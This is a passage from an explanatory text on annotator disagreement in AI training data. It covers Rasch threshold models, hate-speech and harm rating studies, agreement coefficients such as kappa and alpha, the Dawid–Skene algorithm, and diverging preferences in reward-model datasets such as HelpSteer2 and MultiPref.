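| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Different thresholds were enough to explain the disagreement about fruit, vegetables and furniture. Explaining the disagreement about the other five categories also required different criteria, even though all the students were taking the same course and answered in the same auditorium. The correlations show that the groups still agreed about most items.

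To find out what the groups attended to, Verheyen and Storms asked other students to list attributes that matter for each category, and five more students to mark which items had each attribute. They reduced the attributes to a few dimensions and checked which dimensions predicted each group's item positions. Both sports groups gave weight to physical exertion, and the group that favored darts also gave weight to having rules, being played indoors and being done individually.

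The results for fish are harder to interpret. Both groups gave weight to living under water. In the larger group, creatures that people eat were less likely to count as fish. In the smaller group, creatures with a tail and eyes were less likely to count, and these students accepted oysters more readily than whales. Hardly anyone would say that a fish should lack eyes, so these students may have been thinking of something like seafood. The dimensions describe a pattern in the answers, which need not be a rule that anyone had in mind.

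### When noise could look like a group

With few people or few answers from each, a few chance reversals can look like a second ordering, and the penalty for extra groups only partly prevents this. The procedure might also give a separate group to careless students who circled answers at random, because they would all have roughly the same flat ordering, with no item much more acceptable than another.

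Verheyen and Storms checked their solution for sports by comparing predicted and actual answers. The one-group model predicted acceptance rates for chess, billiards, hiking and darts between those of the two groups, while the two-group model matched the rates in both. This check is partly circular because the researchers used the same answers to sort the students into groups. The attributes are better evidence because they came from people other than these students. It would also help to simulate answers from the one-group model and count how often the procedure still finds two groups.

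Even when people really do differ in their criteria, they need not fall into separate groups. Verheyen and Storms concede that their method may sort students into groups when the students actually vary continuously in how much they care about rules.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by fixing the groups in advance. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, compared people under 62 with older people, using the same eight categories and 1,868 adults from across Flanders. They measured threshold differences by comparing the groups' average thresholds. They counted an item as showing a criteria difference if people with the same threshold but from different age groups had different chances of accepting it.

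Older adults had lower thresholds for fish and vegetables, among both men and women. In the other categories, the differences mostly pointed the same way but were less certain. On average, about three of the 24 items in a category had different positions for the two age groups. For instance, older women were more likely to accept scorpions and spiders as insects, and younger women were more likely to accept worms and maggots. When the researchers simulated assigning people to groups at random, only 0.02 items per category differed, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The differences in position were still small overall, since the two age groups' item positions correlated at more than 0.99.

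### Ten questions about hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of model to a value-laden label, hate speech, in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They paid workers in the United States to judge comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The resulting Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, according to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). Sachdeva and Boudol have since placed language models on the corpus's scale.

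Kennedy's team thought that a single yes/no question hides what annotators disagree about, so they asked ten questions about each comment. Annotators judged the comment's sentiment, whether it respected, insulted, humiliated or dehumanized a group, whether it presented the group as inferior, and whether it attacked or defended the group. They also judged whether it called for violence or genocide. The tenth question asked whether the comment met a given definition of hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

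The many-facet Rasch model handles several questions and graded answers by adding terms to the formula. It gives the log-odds that an annotator chooses answer k over the next less hateful answer, k − 1:

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τk

- θ is the comment's position on the hate speech scale.
- δ is the question's difficulty, or how hateful a comment has to be before annotators tend to say yes. The estimates ran from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide.
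- α is the annotator's threshold, which the researchers call severity. An annotator with a high α is slower to call things hateful.
- τk is the extra step between neighboring answers, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

A comment in the corpus that calls people cockroaches has a score of 1.51, and the question about dehumanizing has a difficulty of 0.61. If the question has only two answers, the step term drops out, and an annotator with α = 0 would say yes with log-odds of 1.51 − 0.61 = 0.90, a probability of 71 percent. For an annotator with α = 1, the probability would be 48 percent. For the question about genocide, the corresponding probabilities are 17 and 7 percent.

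The annotators had trouble using all the answer options consistently, so the researchers merged some of them. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the questions on status, dehumanizing, violence, genocide and hate speech ended up with only two options each. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a study that reuses the corpus, scores run from −8.21 for the most supportive comments to 6.30 for the most hateful, with a standard deviation of 2.31.

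The model can separate strict annotators from mild comments only if the annotators' work overlaps. If one person labeled comments that nobody else saw and called few of them hateful, the person might be strict or the comments might be mild. Each annotator in the corpus judged 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set whose comments received between 500 and 1,200 ratings each, and most of the other comments went to four annotators each. These shared comments allowed the researchers to compare any two annotators' thresholds.

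### Consistency in place of agreement

Dataset builders commonly judge label quality by annotator agreement, using statistics such as kappa and alpha. Kennedy and colleagues argue that agreement is the wrong test here. If one annotator has a high threshold and another a low one, they ought to give different answers about many comments, and the model subtracts that difference. The model does require annotators to apply their own threshold consistently. Annotators who share a bias can also agree perfectly and still put a comment in the wrong place on the scale.

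To measure consistency, the researchers compared each annotator's answers with the model's predictions for that person. The resulting statistic, infit, is about 1 if the answers vary as much as the model expects. It is higher for erratic answers and lower for answers that vary too little, such as the same choice every time. The researchers removed 31.6 percent of the annotators, including those whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37, those who rarely noticed that a comment was about a group, and those who finished implausibly fast or failed other checks.

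This procedure could also remove a careful annotator who has unusual criteria. The many-facet model gives each comment one position for everyone, so the answers of an annotator like Carla, who orders the items differently, would look erratic. Such people may well exist for hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws on interviews with seven researchers who had experienced or studied online hate, and on ten more who sorted the themes. The resulting list of what people consider includes the speaker, the target, the context, the intention and the impact as well as the words themselves. An annotator who cares mostly about intention will not order comments exactly as one who cares mostly about impact does. The cut-off of 1.9 is generous enough to keep mild cases, but the infit statistic alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who consistently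 applies different criteria. The researchers who used this cut-off left tests for such differences to later work.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that annotators' votes on the yes/no hate speech question explained only 36 percent of the variation in the scale's scores. A vote among four people is a coarse measure, and a yes/no question can't separate a neutral comment from a supportive one, or an insult from a call for genocide, so the remaining 64 percent shouldn't be attributed to differences in threshold. Still, the comparison shows how much information is lost when a soft label records the answers to only one question.

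The paper describes the annotators' thresholds as bias to be removed. Removing them makes sense when measuring how hateful a comment is relative to others, but a platform or an AI developer also has to decide how hateful is too hateful. The annotators' thresholds are opinions on that question, and subtracting them leaves the decision to whoever sets the cut-off on the resulting scale.

### Veterinary harm ratings

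In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) used the many-facet model to analyze ratings of harm. They had six language models answer 67 veterinary questions and split parts of the answers into 4,068 claims. Three annotators rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how much harm could result if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. At least one of the three was a practicing vet, and the others were often students or recent graduates. A wrong drug dose, for example, could score 5 because it could injure the animal directly.

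The annotators' agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give. Kartáč and colleagues then fitted a model that gave each annotator a separate threshold for every step on the scale. The thresholds differed substantially between annotators, but each annotator's answers were about as consistent as the model expected, with infit values close to 1. The researchers conclude that the annotators mostly differed in how they used the scale, rather than scoring erratically.

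The experiments on stated purposes left open whether detailed guidelines would bring people's thresholds together. These annotators had a rubric with worked examples and had completed a pilot round, but their thresholds still differed. The study had no comparison group without a rubric, so the guidelines may have narrowed the differences somewhat.

The researchers also changed how they combined the ratings. A plain average would make a claim look safer than it should if it happened to go to three annotators with high thresholds, so they calculated the score that an annotator with average thresholds would be expected to give. Their evidence that the disagreement is orderly is limited. A model with so many thresholds can fit a lot of variation, and a good fit doesn't prove that all the annotators would rank the claims in the same order. The paper still lists the low agreement as a limitation.

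### What cancels when annotators compare

All these studies used absolute labels, whereas reward models learn mostly from comparisons. For comparisons, the Rasch model has a useful consequence. Suppose an annotator with threshold t judges texts A and B separately, at positions hA and hB on a scale of harm, and calls exactly one of them harmful. The odds that it is A are:

[P(yes to A) × P(no to B)] / [P(no to A) × P(yes to B)] = exp(hA − t)/exp(hB − t) = exp(hA − hB)

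The threshold cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model with the harm positions as scores. For the texts at 1 and 0, the annotator in the first table with threshold −1 has products of 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 and 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09. The annotator with threshold 1 has products of 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.37 and 0.50 × 0.27 = 0.13. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for both annotators, so both pick the text at 1 in 73 percent of such cases, although they often disagree about whether either text is harmful. The threshold also cancels if annotators compare the two texts side by side, because (hA − t) − (hB − t) = hA − hB.

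A developer can pool comparisons from strict and lenient annotators without mixing their standards, provided they all judge the same quality. Thresholds matter again if annotators also rate how much better one answer is or can declare a tie, because they can differ in how large a gap they require for "much better" and how small a gap they count as a tie.

Differences in criteria do not cancel. Suppose the students in the sports study had to say which is more of a sport, hiking or darts. If we use each group's item positions and again assume a slope of 1, the group that favors darts would choose hiking 16 percent of the time, and the group that favors hiking would choose it 80 percent. Pooled, they would choose hiking 48 percent of the time. A reward model with one score per item would learn nearly equal scores for hiking and darts, which would be wrong for both groups.

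### Refusals and harm thresholds

The threshold cancels only if the annotator compares two amounts of the same quality. Choosing between a refusal and an answer that does what the user asked is a different kind of decision. If annotators compared only how harmful the two responses are, they would nearly always prefer the refusal, but many presumably think that an AI system should refuse only when the answer would be too harmful. These annotators have to decide whether the answer's harm h exceeds their threshold t, so their log-odds of preferring the refusal are h − t, just as for an absolute label.

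The two annotators chose identically when they compared two texts for harm, but for an answer at h = 0, the annotator with threshold −1 would prefer the refusal 73 percent of the time and the annotator with threshold 1 would prefer it 27 percent of the time.

Annotators who seem to differ in thresholds might really differ in criteria. An annotator may weigh an answer's usefulness u against its harm h, counting a refusal as zero on both, and prefer the refusal when h is greater than w × u, where w is the weight on usefulness. For any single answer, w × u works exactly like a threshold on harm, so one comparison can't show which account is right. The difference appears when usefulness varies. Making an answer more useful but no more harmful doesn't change the preference of an annotator with a fixed threshold, whereas an annotator who weighs the two will accept more harm from a more useful answer.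 A developer could test this by having the same annotators compare refusals with answers that are about equally harmful but differ in usefulness.

Thresholds can also affect the choice when neither answer is a refusal. If the guidelines require annotators to always prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one, an annotator whose threshold falls between the two answers will choose the safer one, while an annotator who considers both harmless can choose the more useful one.

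On either account, the refusal comparisons depend on who makes them. If one group of annotators labels the medical requests and another labels the security requests, a reward model could learn to favor refusals more in one subject than in the other only because the annotators differed. Giving all annotators some of the same comparisons, as Kennedy and colleagues did with their reference comments, would let a developer detect and correct for this.

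## Agreement statistics and what they leave out

Researchers who collect several labels per text usually report how much their annotators agreed. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of texts that two annotators labeled alike. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two annotators who each called a random 90 percent of texts harmless, without reading them, would agree 82 percent of the time. Agreement coefficients are designed to correct for this.

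### Kappa and alpha

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960:

kappa = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree no more than chance would give, and negative if they do worse than that. Cohen calculated C from how often each annotator uses each label. Here are two sets of 100 texts with the same raw agreement:

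| | Balanced set | Rare-harm set |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 40 | 80 |
| Only annotator 1 says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator 2 says harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the balanced set, annotator 1 calls 50 texts harmful and annotator 2 calls 55 harmful. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. In the rare-harm set, annotator 1 calls 10 texts harmful and annotator 2 calls 15 harmful. Chance agreement rises to 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.07/0.22 ≈ 0.32.

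Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but pools all annotators' labels before calculating C. In the balanced set, 105 of the 200 labels are "harmful", so C is 0.525² + 0.475², or 0.501. Alpha is 0.70 for that set and 0.31 for the rare-harm set. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced data.

For graded answers, Cohen later proposed weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. The weights are commonly the squared distances between labels. Suppose two annotators sort 90 texts as harmless, borderline or harmful, each uses every label 30 times, and they disagree about 12 texts. Ordinary kappa is 0.80 whichever labels they confuse. The squared distances expected by chance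 add up to 120. If all 12 disagreements are between neighboring labels, the observed squared distances add up to 12 and weighted kappa is 0.90. If all 12 are between harmless and harmful, they add up to 48 and weighted kappa is 0.60. Alpha can use distances in the same way.

None of these coefficients shows why annotators disagree. If annotator 2 alone had called all 15 disputed texts in the balanced set harmful, the likely explanation would be a lower threshold for calling a text harmful, but kappa would rise only from 0.70 to 0.71.

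### Why rare harms look unreliable

Kappa can be low when one category is rare, even if annotators are usually accurate. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give the example of two annotators who are each 90 percent accurate on a task where 95 percent of items belong to one category. They calculate a kappa of −0.05, which is too low because they use the annotators' accuracy as the rate of agreement. If the annotators' errors are independent, they agree 82 percent of the time and kappa is 0.25. Kappa would be 0.64 if the categories were equally common. A developer can therefore raise kappa just by adding more harmful texts to the sample, and kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful text aren't comparable.

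Although the low kappa is a poor measure of these annotators' accuracy, it does reflect a real problem with the harmful labels. When 5 percent of texts are harmful, the annotators flag 14 percent of texts, and only about a third of their flags are correct. In the rare-harm set above, when one annotator calls a text harmful, the other agrees only 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent in the balanced set. Reporting agreement separately for each label would show this problem without making the annotators look worse than they are.

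The usual cut-offs don't take this into account. The best-known scale comes from the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, but researchers still use the labels as if they were findings. For example, *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020) reports kappas of 0.529 and 0.572 as moderate agreement. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

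On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement is substantial in the balanced set but only fair in the rare-harm set. With 100 texts, even those grades are uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for kappa is about 0.56 to 0.84 in the balanced set and about 0.06 to 0.58 in the rare-harm set. The cut-offs matter because dataset builders often measure agreement on a small sample and, once it is high enough, have a single annotator label each remaining item, as Passonneau and Carpenter describe.

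### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A coefficient describes a whole dataset and doesn't help anyone choose a label for a particular text. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed that problem for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers and nobody knew the true one. Their algorithm estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together. For harm labels it works like this:

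1. Guess each text's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate what share of texts is harmful, and how often each annotator says "harmful" about harmful texts and about harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each text is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each text as partly harmful and partly harmless according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

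Passonneau and Carpenter give a set of rates that shows what step 3 can do. Suppose 20 percent of texts are harmful. Two annotators call a text harmful and a third calls it harmless. The first annotator says "harmful" about 75 percent of harmful texts and 40 percent of harmless ones, and the second about 65 and 30 percent. The third says "harmless" about 10 percent of harmful texts and 80 percent of harmless ones. The two possibilities compare as follows:

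- Harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the text is harmful is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, although the majority labeled it "harmful". The probability is low because harmful texts are uncommon and the two annotators who chose "harmful" often give that label to harmless texts.

Dawid–Skene improves on majority vote when each item has one correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators of varying accuracy and found that it recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels.

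Suppose that five annotators label 100 texts without making any accidental errors. All five call 40 texts harmful and 40 harmless. The other 20 texts quote a slur in order to condemn it, and the same three annotators call all of these harmless while the other two call them harmful. Majority vote labels all 20 harmless. In step 2, the three annotators then appear to have made no errors, and the other two appear to have wrongly labeled 20 of 60 harmless texts as harmful.

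Step 3 uses 0.01 and 0.99 in place of rates of 0 and 1, so that nothing is impossible. For each disputed text, "harmful" gets 0.4 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000004, and "harmless" gets 0.6 × 0.99³ × 0.33², or about 0.065. The probability that the text is harmful is therefore about six in a million, whereas a soft label would have been 0.4. Further rounds don't help, because the algorithm assumes one true label per text and infers each annotator's reliability from the others' answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels".

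Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same effect in a larger simulation. They divided 150 simulated annotators into a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the two groups differed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other methods, including majority vote, still recovered the majority's views but got more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG, their alternative, estimates a separate true label for each group and did much better. The test favored NUTMEG because the method was given each annotator's group, which it requires, and the simulated annotators behaved as it assumes.

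Filtering out unreliable annotators can do similar damage. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other checks. One, DICES-350, contains AI-safety ratings from 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored annotators by average kappa and by two other common methods, then removed the lowest scorers. Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer often agrees with the majority, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter.

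### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that disagreement is "not noise but signal". In their experiments, crowd workers decided what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The workers all agreed that a sentence describing antibiotics as a first-line treatment for typhus expressed treatment. They disagreed about a sentence reporting that, with antibiotics scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. This sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. The disagreement showed that the sentence was unclear, which a majority label would have hidden.

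Aroyo and Welty also doubt that more detailed guidelines help. They cite a 2002 annotation project whose rules treated geographic relations as static. Under those rules, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital counted as placing her there. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree on a label that many of them may think is wrong.

Their conclusion that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes far beyond this evidence. Even though an unclear sentence can have two reasonable readings, whether antibiotics treat typhus is not a matter of opinion.

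Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "human label variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that only one answer can be right. Human label variation covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. It excludes errors such as slips of attention, but Plank describes telling errors apart from variation as an open problem.

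Even Aroyo and Welty need a notion of error. Their method, CrowdTruth, marks a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. An annotator who consistently applied criteria that no one else used would also be marked as low quality. Fleisig and colleagues tested CrowdTruth alongside other filters and found that it reduced the variety of labels faster than the others did.

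### Asking annotators to check their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from variation by having annotators judge their own earlier answers. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or neither. Four trained annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation.

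Annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and had to decide whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that it followed, and another that the text contradicted it. Both later rejected their own explanations, which left the answer that the maximum price can't be determined from the text.

Annotators rejected 11 percent of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels across the 500 items, 129 (about 15 percent) turned out to be errors. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. But items still had 1.5 different labels on average after annotators had removed their own mistakes. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these proportions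 don't apply to ordinary data.

The experiment also gives an estimate of how risky it is to treat unpopular labels as mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least-chosen labels, 42 were errors, nearly three times the overall rate. At least one annotator still defended each of the other 58.

When annotators check their own labels, someone who misunderstands the task in the same way twice will approve the mistake, and someone who reads three colleagues' explanations may give up a defensible view. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data and found that some items were harder for everyone, some annotators were consistently stricter than others, and certain pairs tended to accept each other's reasoning. They take this as evidence for several coherent interpretations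 rather than one shared truth. They had only four annotators, so the estimates are rough, and they acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both texts.

### Recording views or applying a rule

Whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labeling. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labeling, they apply someone else's written view, such as a platform's content policy. An annotator who finds a post hateful but sees that the policy allows it should label it hateful in a descriptive task and not hateful in a prescriptive one.

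Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised kappa greatly, but a short definition had no effect. This fits Hampton's finding that stating a purpose alone didn't make people categorize things more alike. Label frequencies don't explain the rise in kappa, because the reported figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups, between 0.67 and 0.72.

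How a developer should respond to a low kappa therefore depends on the task. In a prescriptive task, it means that the guidelines are unclear or that annotators aren't following them, which the developer should fix. In a descriptive task, it may mean only that people hold different views, although carelessness can produce the same figure. Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets that don't choose between the two aims. A request to mark "harmful" text with a one-line definition is nominally prescriptive, but the third group's results suggest that annotators will answer it with their own opinions.

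Descriptive labels are expensive to collect properly, because reliably estimating what share of a population would call each text harmful takes dozens of annotators or more per text, drawn from that population. If the share is 40 percent, a random sample of five annotators has about a one in three chance of containing a majority who would call the text harmful.

### Drawing a sharp line through a graded concept

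Many legal limits draw a sharp line through something that comes in degrees. With a speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour, drivers know in advance what is allowed and are all treated alike, although driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51. AI developers have similar reasons to want consistent refusals. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule makes the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it.

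A speed limit is easy to apply because an instrument measures speed. Most rules about text contain more graded words, such as "detailed" instructions or "serious" injury, and annotators need thresholds for those too. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. A developer could use a rule that is easier to check, such as whether an answer names a chemical and its quantity, but that rule would flag recipes for cleaning products and miss a dangerous hint. Legal systems face the same trade-off, and for some questions they keep a vague standard, such as reasonable care, for judges or juries to apply.

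Even when a decision must be yes or no, it is worth recording degrees of harm, because the developer can then change the threshold later without paying for new labels. Similarly, police could work out how many drivers would break a lower speed limit if they had recorded each driver's speed, but not if they had recorded only "speeding" or "not speeding". *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a related precaution for prescriptive labels, in which annotators record which guidelines they applied to each text as well as the resulting label. If the policy changes, the developer can find the texts it affects.

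A rule also moves the disagreement from labeling texts to writing the policy. People who disagree with the policy are no longer outvoted on each text, but they may never have had a say in what the policy is. The comparison with law is weakest here, since voters can replace legislators but usually have no such power over an AI company.

### One variance, two shapes

Developers who do keep graded ratings often summarize the disagreement about a text by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose ten annotators rate each of two texts from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic):

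| | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Text 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |

The means and variances are identical, but annotators of the first text form two camps and most annotators of the second chose the middle. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose the opposition index to tell such cases apart:

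index = 2 × min(Plow, Phigh) × (1 − Pmid)

On this scale, Plow is the share of ratings at 0 or 1, Pmid the share at 2, and Phigh the share at 3 or 4. The index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the first text and 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the second. Yes/no labels don't allow this distinction, because the share of yes answers determines the variance.

The index doesn't measure how far apart the groups of ratings are. Five ratings of 0 and five of 4 would also score 1, although their variance is four times as large, so it makes sense to report both the index and the variance. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses another measure, based on whether the ratings have a second peak. It gives 1 for the first text and 0 for the second.

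Zhang and Çöltekin give the example of a comment criticizing men who use insulting words for their girlfriends. Three annotators rated it 0 and two rated it 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, which gives an index of 0.8. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators reacted to the quoted insults and others to the comment's intention, which would mean they applied different criteria. But a high index from five people is weak evidence of stable opposing groups, because five annotators who each tossed a coin between 0 and 2 would produce an index of 0.8 more than 60 percent of the time.

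Zhang and Çöltekin then tested whether a model could predict disagreement from the text alone. They used three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, including Kennedy and colleagues' corpus, and trained small models on top of an existing text encoder. Predicted and actual variance correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models could distinguish texts with some opposition from texts with none, but they predicted an opposition index of only about 0.4 for texts whose actual index was near 1.

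Strongly opposed texts were rare in the training data, and with so few annotators per text, some of the highest scores were probably due to chance. Any sensible model would therefore predict lower values for these texts. A stronger encoder might do better, but Zhang and Çöltekin point out that some of the opposition depends on who happened to rate the text. A model given only the text has no information about that, however good its encoder is.

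## Datasets that keep every annotator's answer

Most published datasets can't be used to study disagreement, because their developers collect several answers per item but release only an average or a majority. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how much information this can remove. Annotators rated pairs of AI answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three annotators rated each sample, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five must have needed the extra two.

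The researchers then kept only the three ratings closest to each other. If five annotators rate an answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, both 1s disappear and the remaining ratings nearly agree. They also dropped samples in which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, about half of the annotations never reached the dataset. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines contributed to the rise, but deleting outlying answers raises agreement regardless of why annotators gave them. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also keeps the three most similar answers. It excludes pairs with large disagreement, treating the disagreement as a sign that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something.

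### Opposite preferences about the same pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released and analyzed the individual annotators' judgments behind the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of AI responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field compared each pair. They could choose a tie or mark one response as slightly or clearly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a strong one.

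A pair has diverging preferences if annotators preferred opposite answers, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Such pairs made up about 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

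Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts also gave different answers on 50.1 percent of MultiPref's pairs. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 pairs where each group's members agreed with each other.

Jha treats this as an effect of whom a developer hires, but chance could produce the same figure. Suppose a pair is a toss-up for all four annotators. If the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the groups will choose opposite winners half the time, leaving ties aside. If about 18 percent of the 2,885 pairs were toss-ups, that would be enough to explain all the reversals. A researcher could measure the effect of expertise by shuffling the labels "expert" and "crowd" among each pair's four annotators and seeing how far the number of reversals falls.

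Despite the reversals, Jha's ranking of the six AI models that had written the answers was the same with either group's labels. Jha estimates that with 20 models the order would almost certainly change somewhere, and conjectures that the reversals could also affect reward models because they learn from individual pairs.

### Ten causes

To find out why preferences diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

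| Cause | What differs between the answers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reasonable reading of the request they follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail they give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, for instance in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge they assume | 10% | 10% |
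| Safety | Whether or how they refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | One answers and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | How they refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line.

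The refusal rows seem to overlap, since two describe the reason for a refusal and two describe what annotators were comparing. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due more to its prompts than to its annotators, because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. All the percentages are rough, since even with 100 pairs per dataset, a share of 20 percent would have a 95 percent interval from about 13 to 29 percent.

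The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

### Whether most disagreement is error

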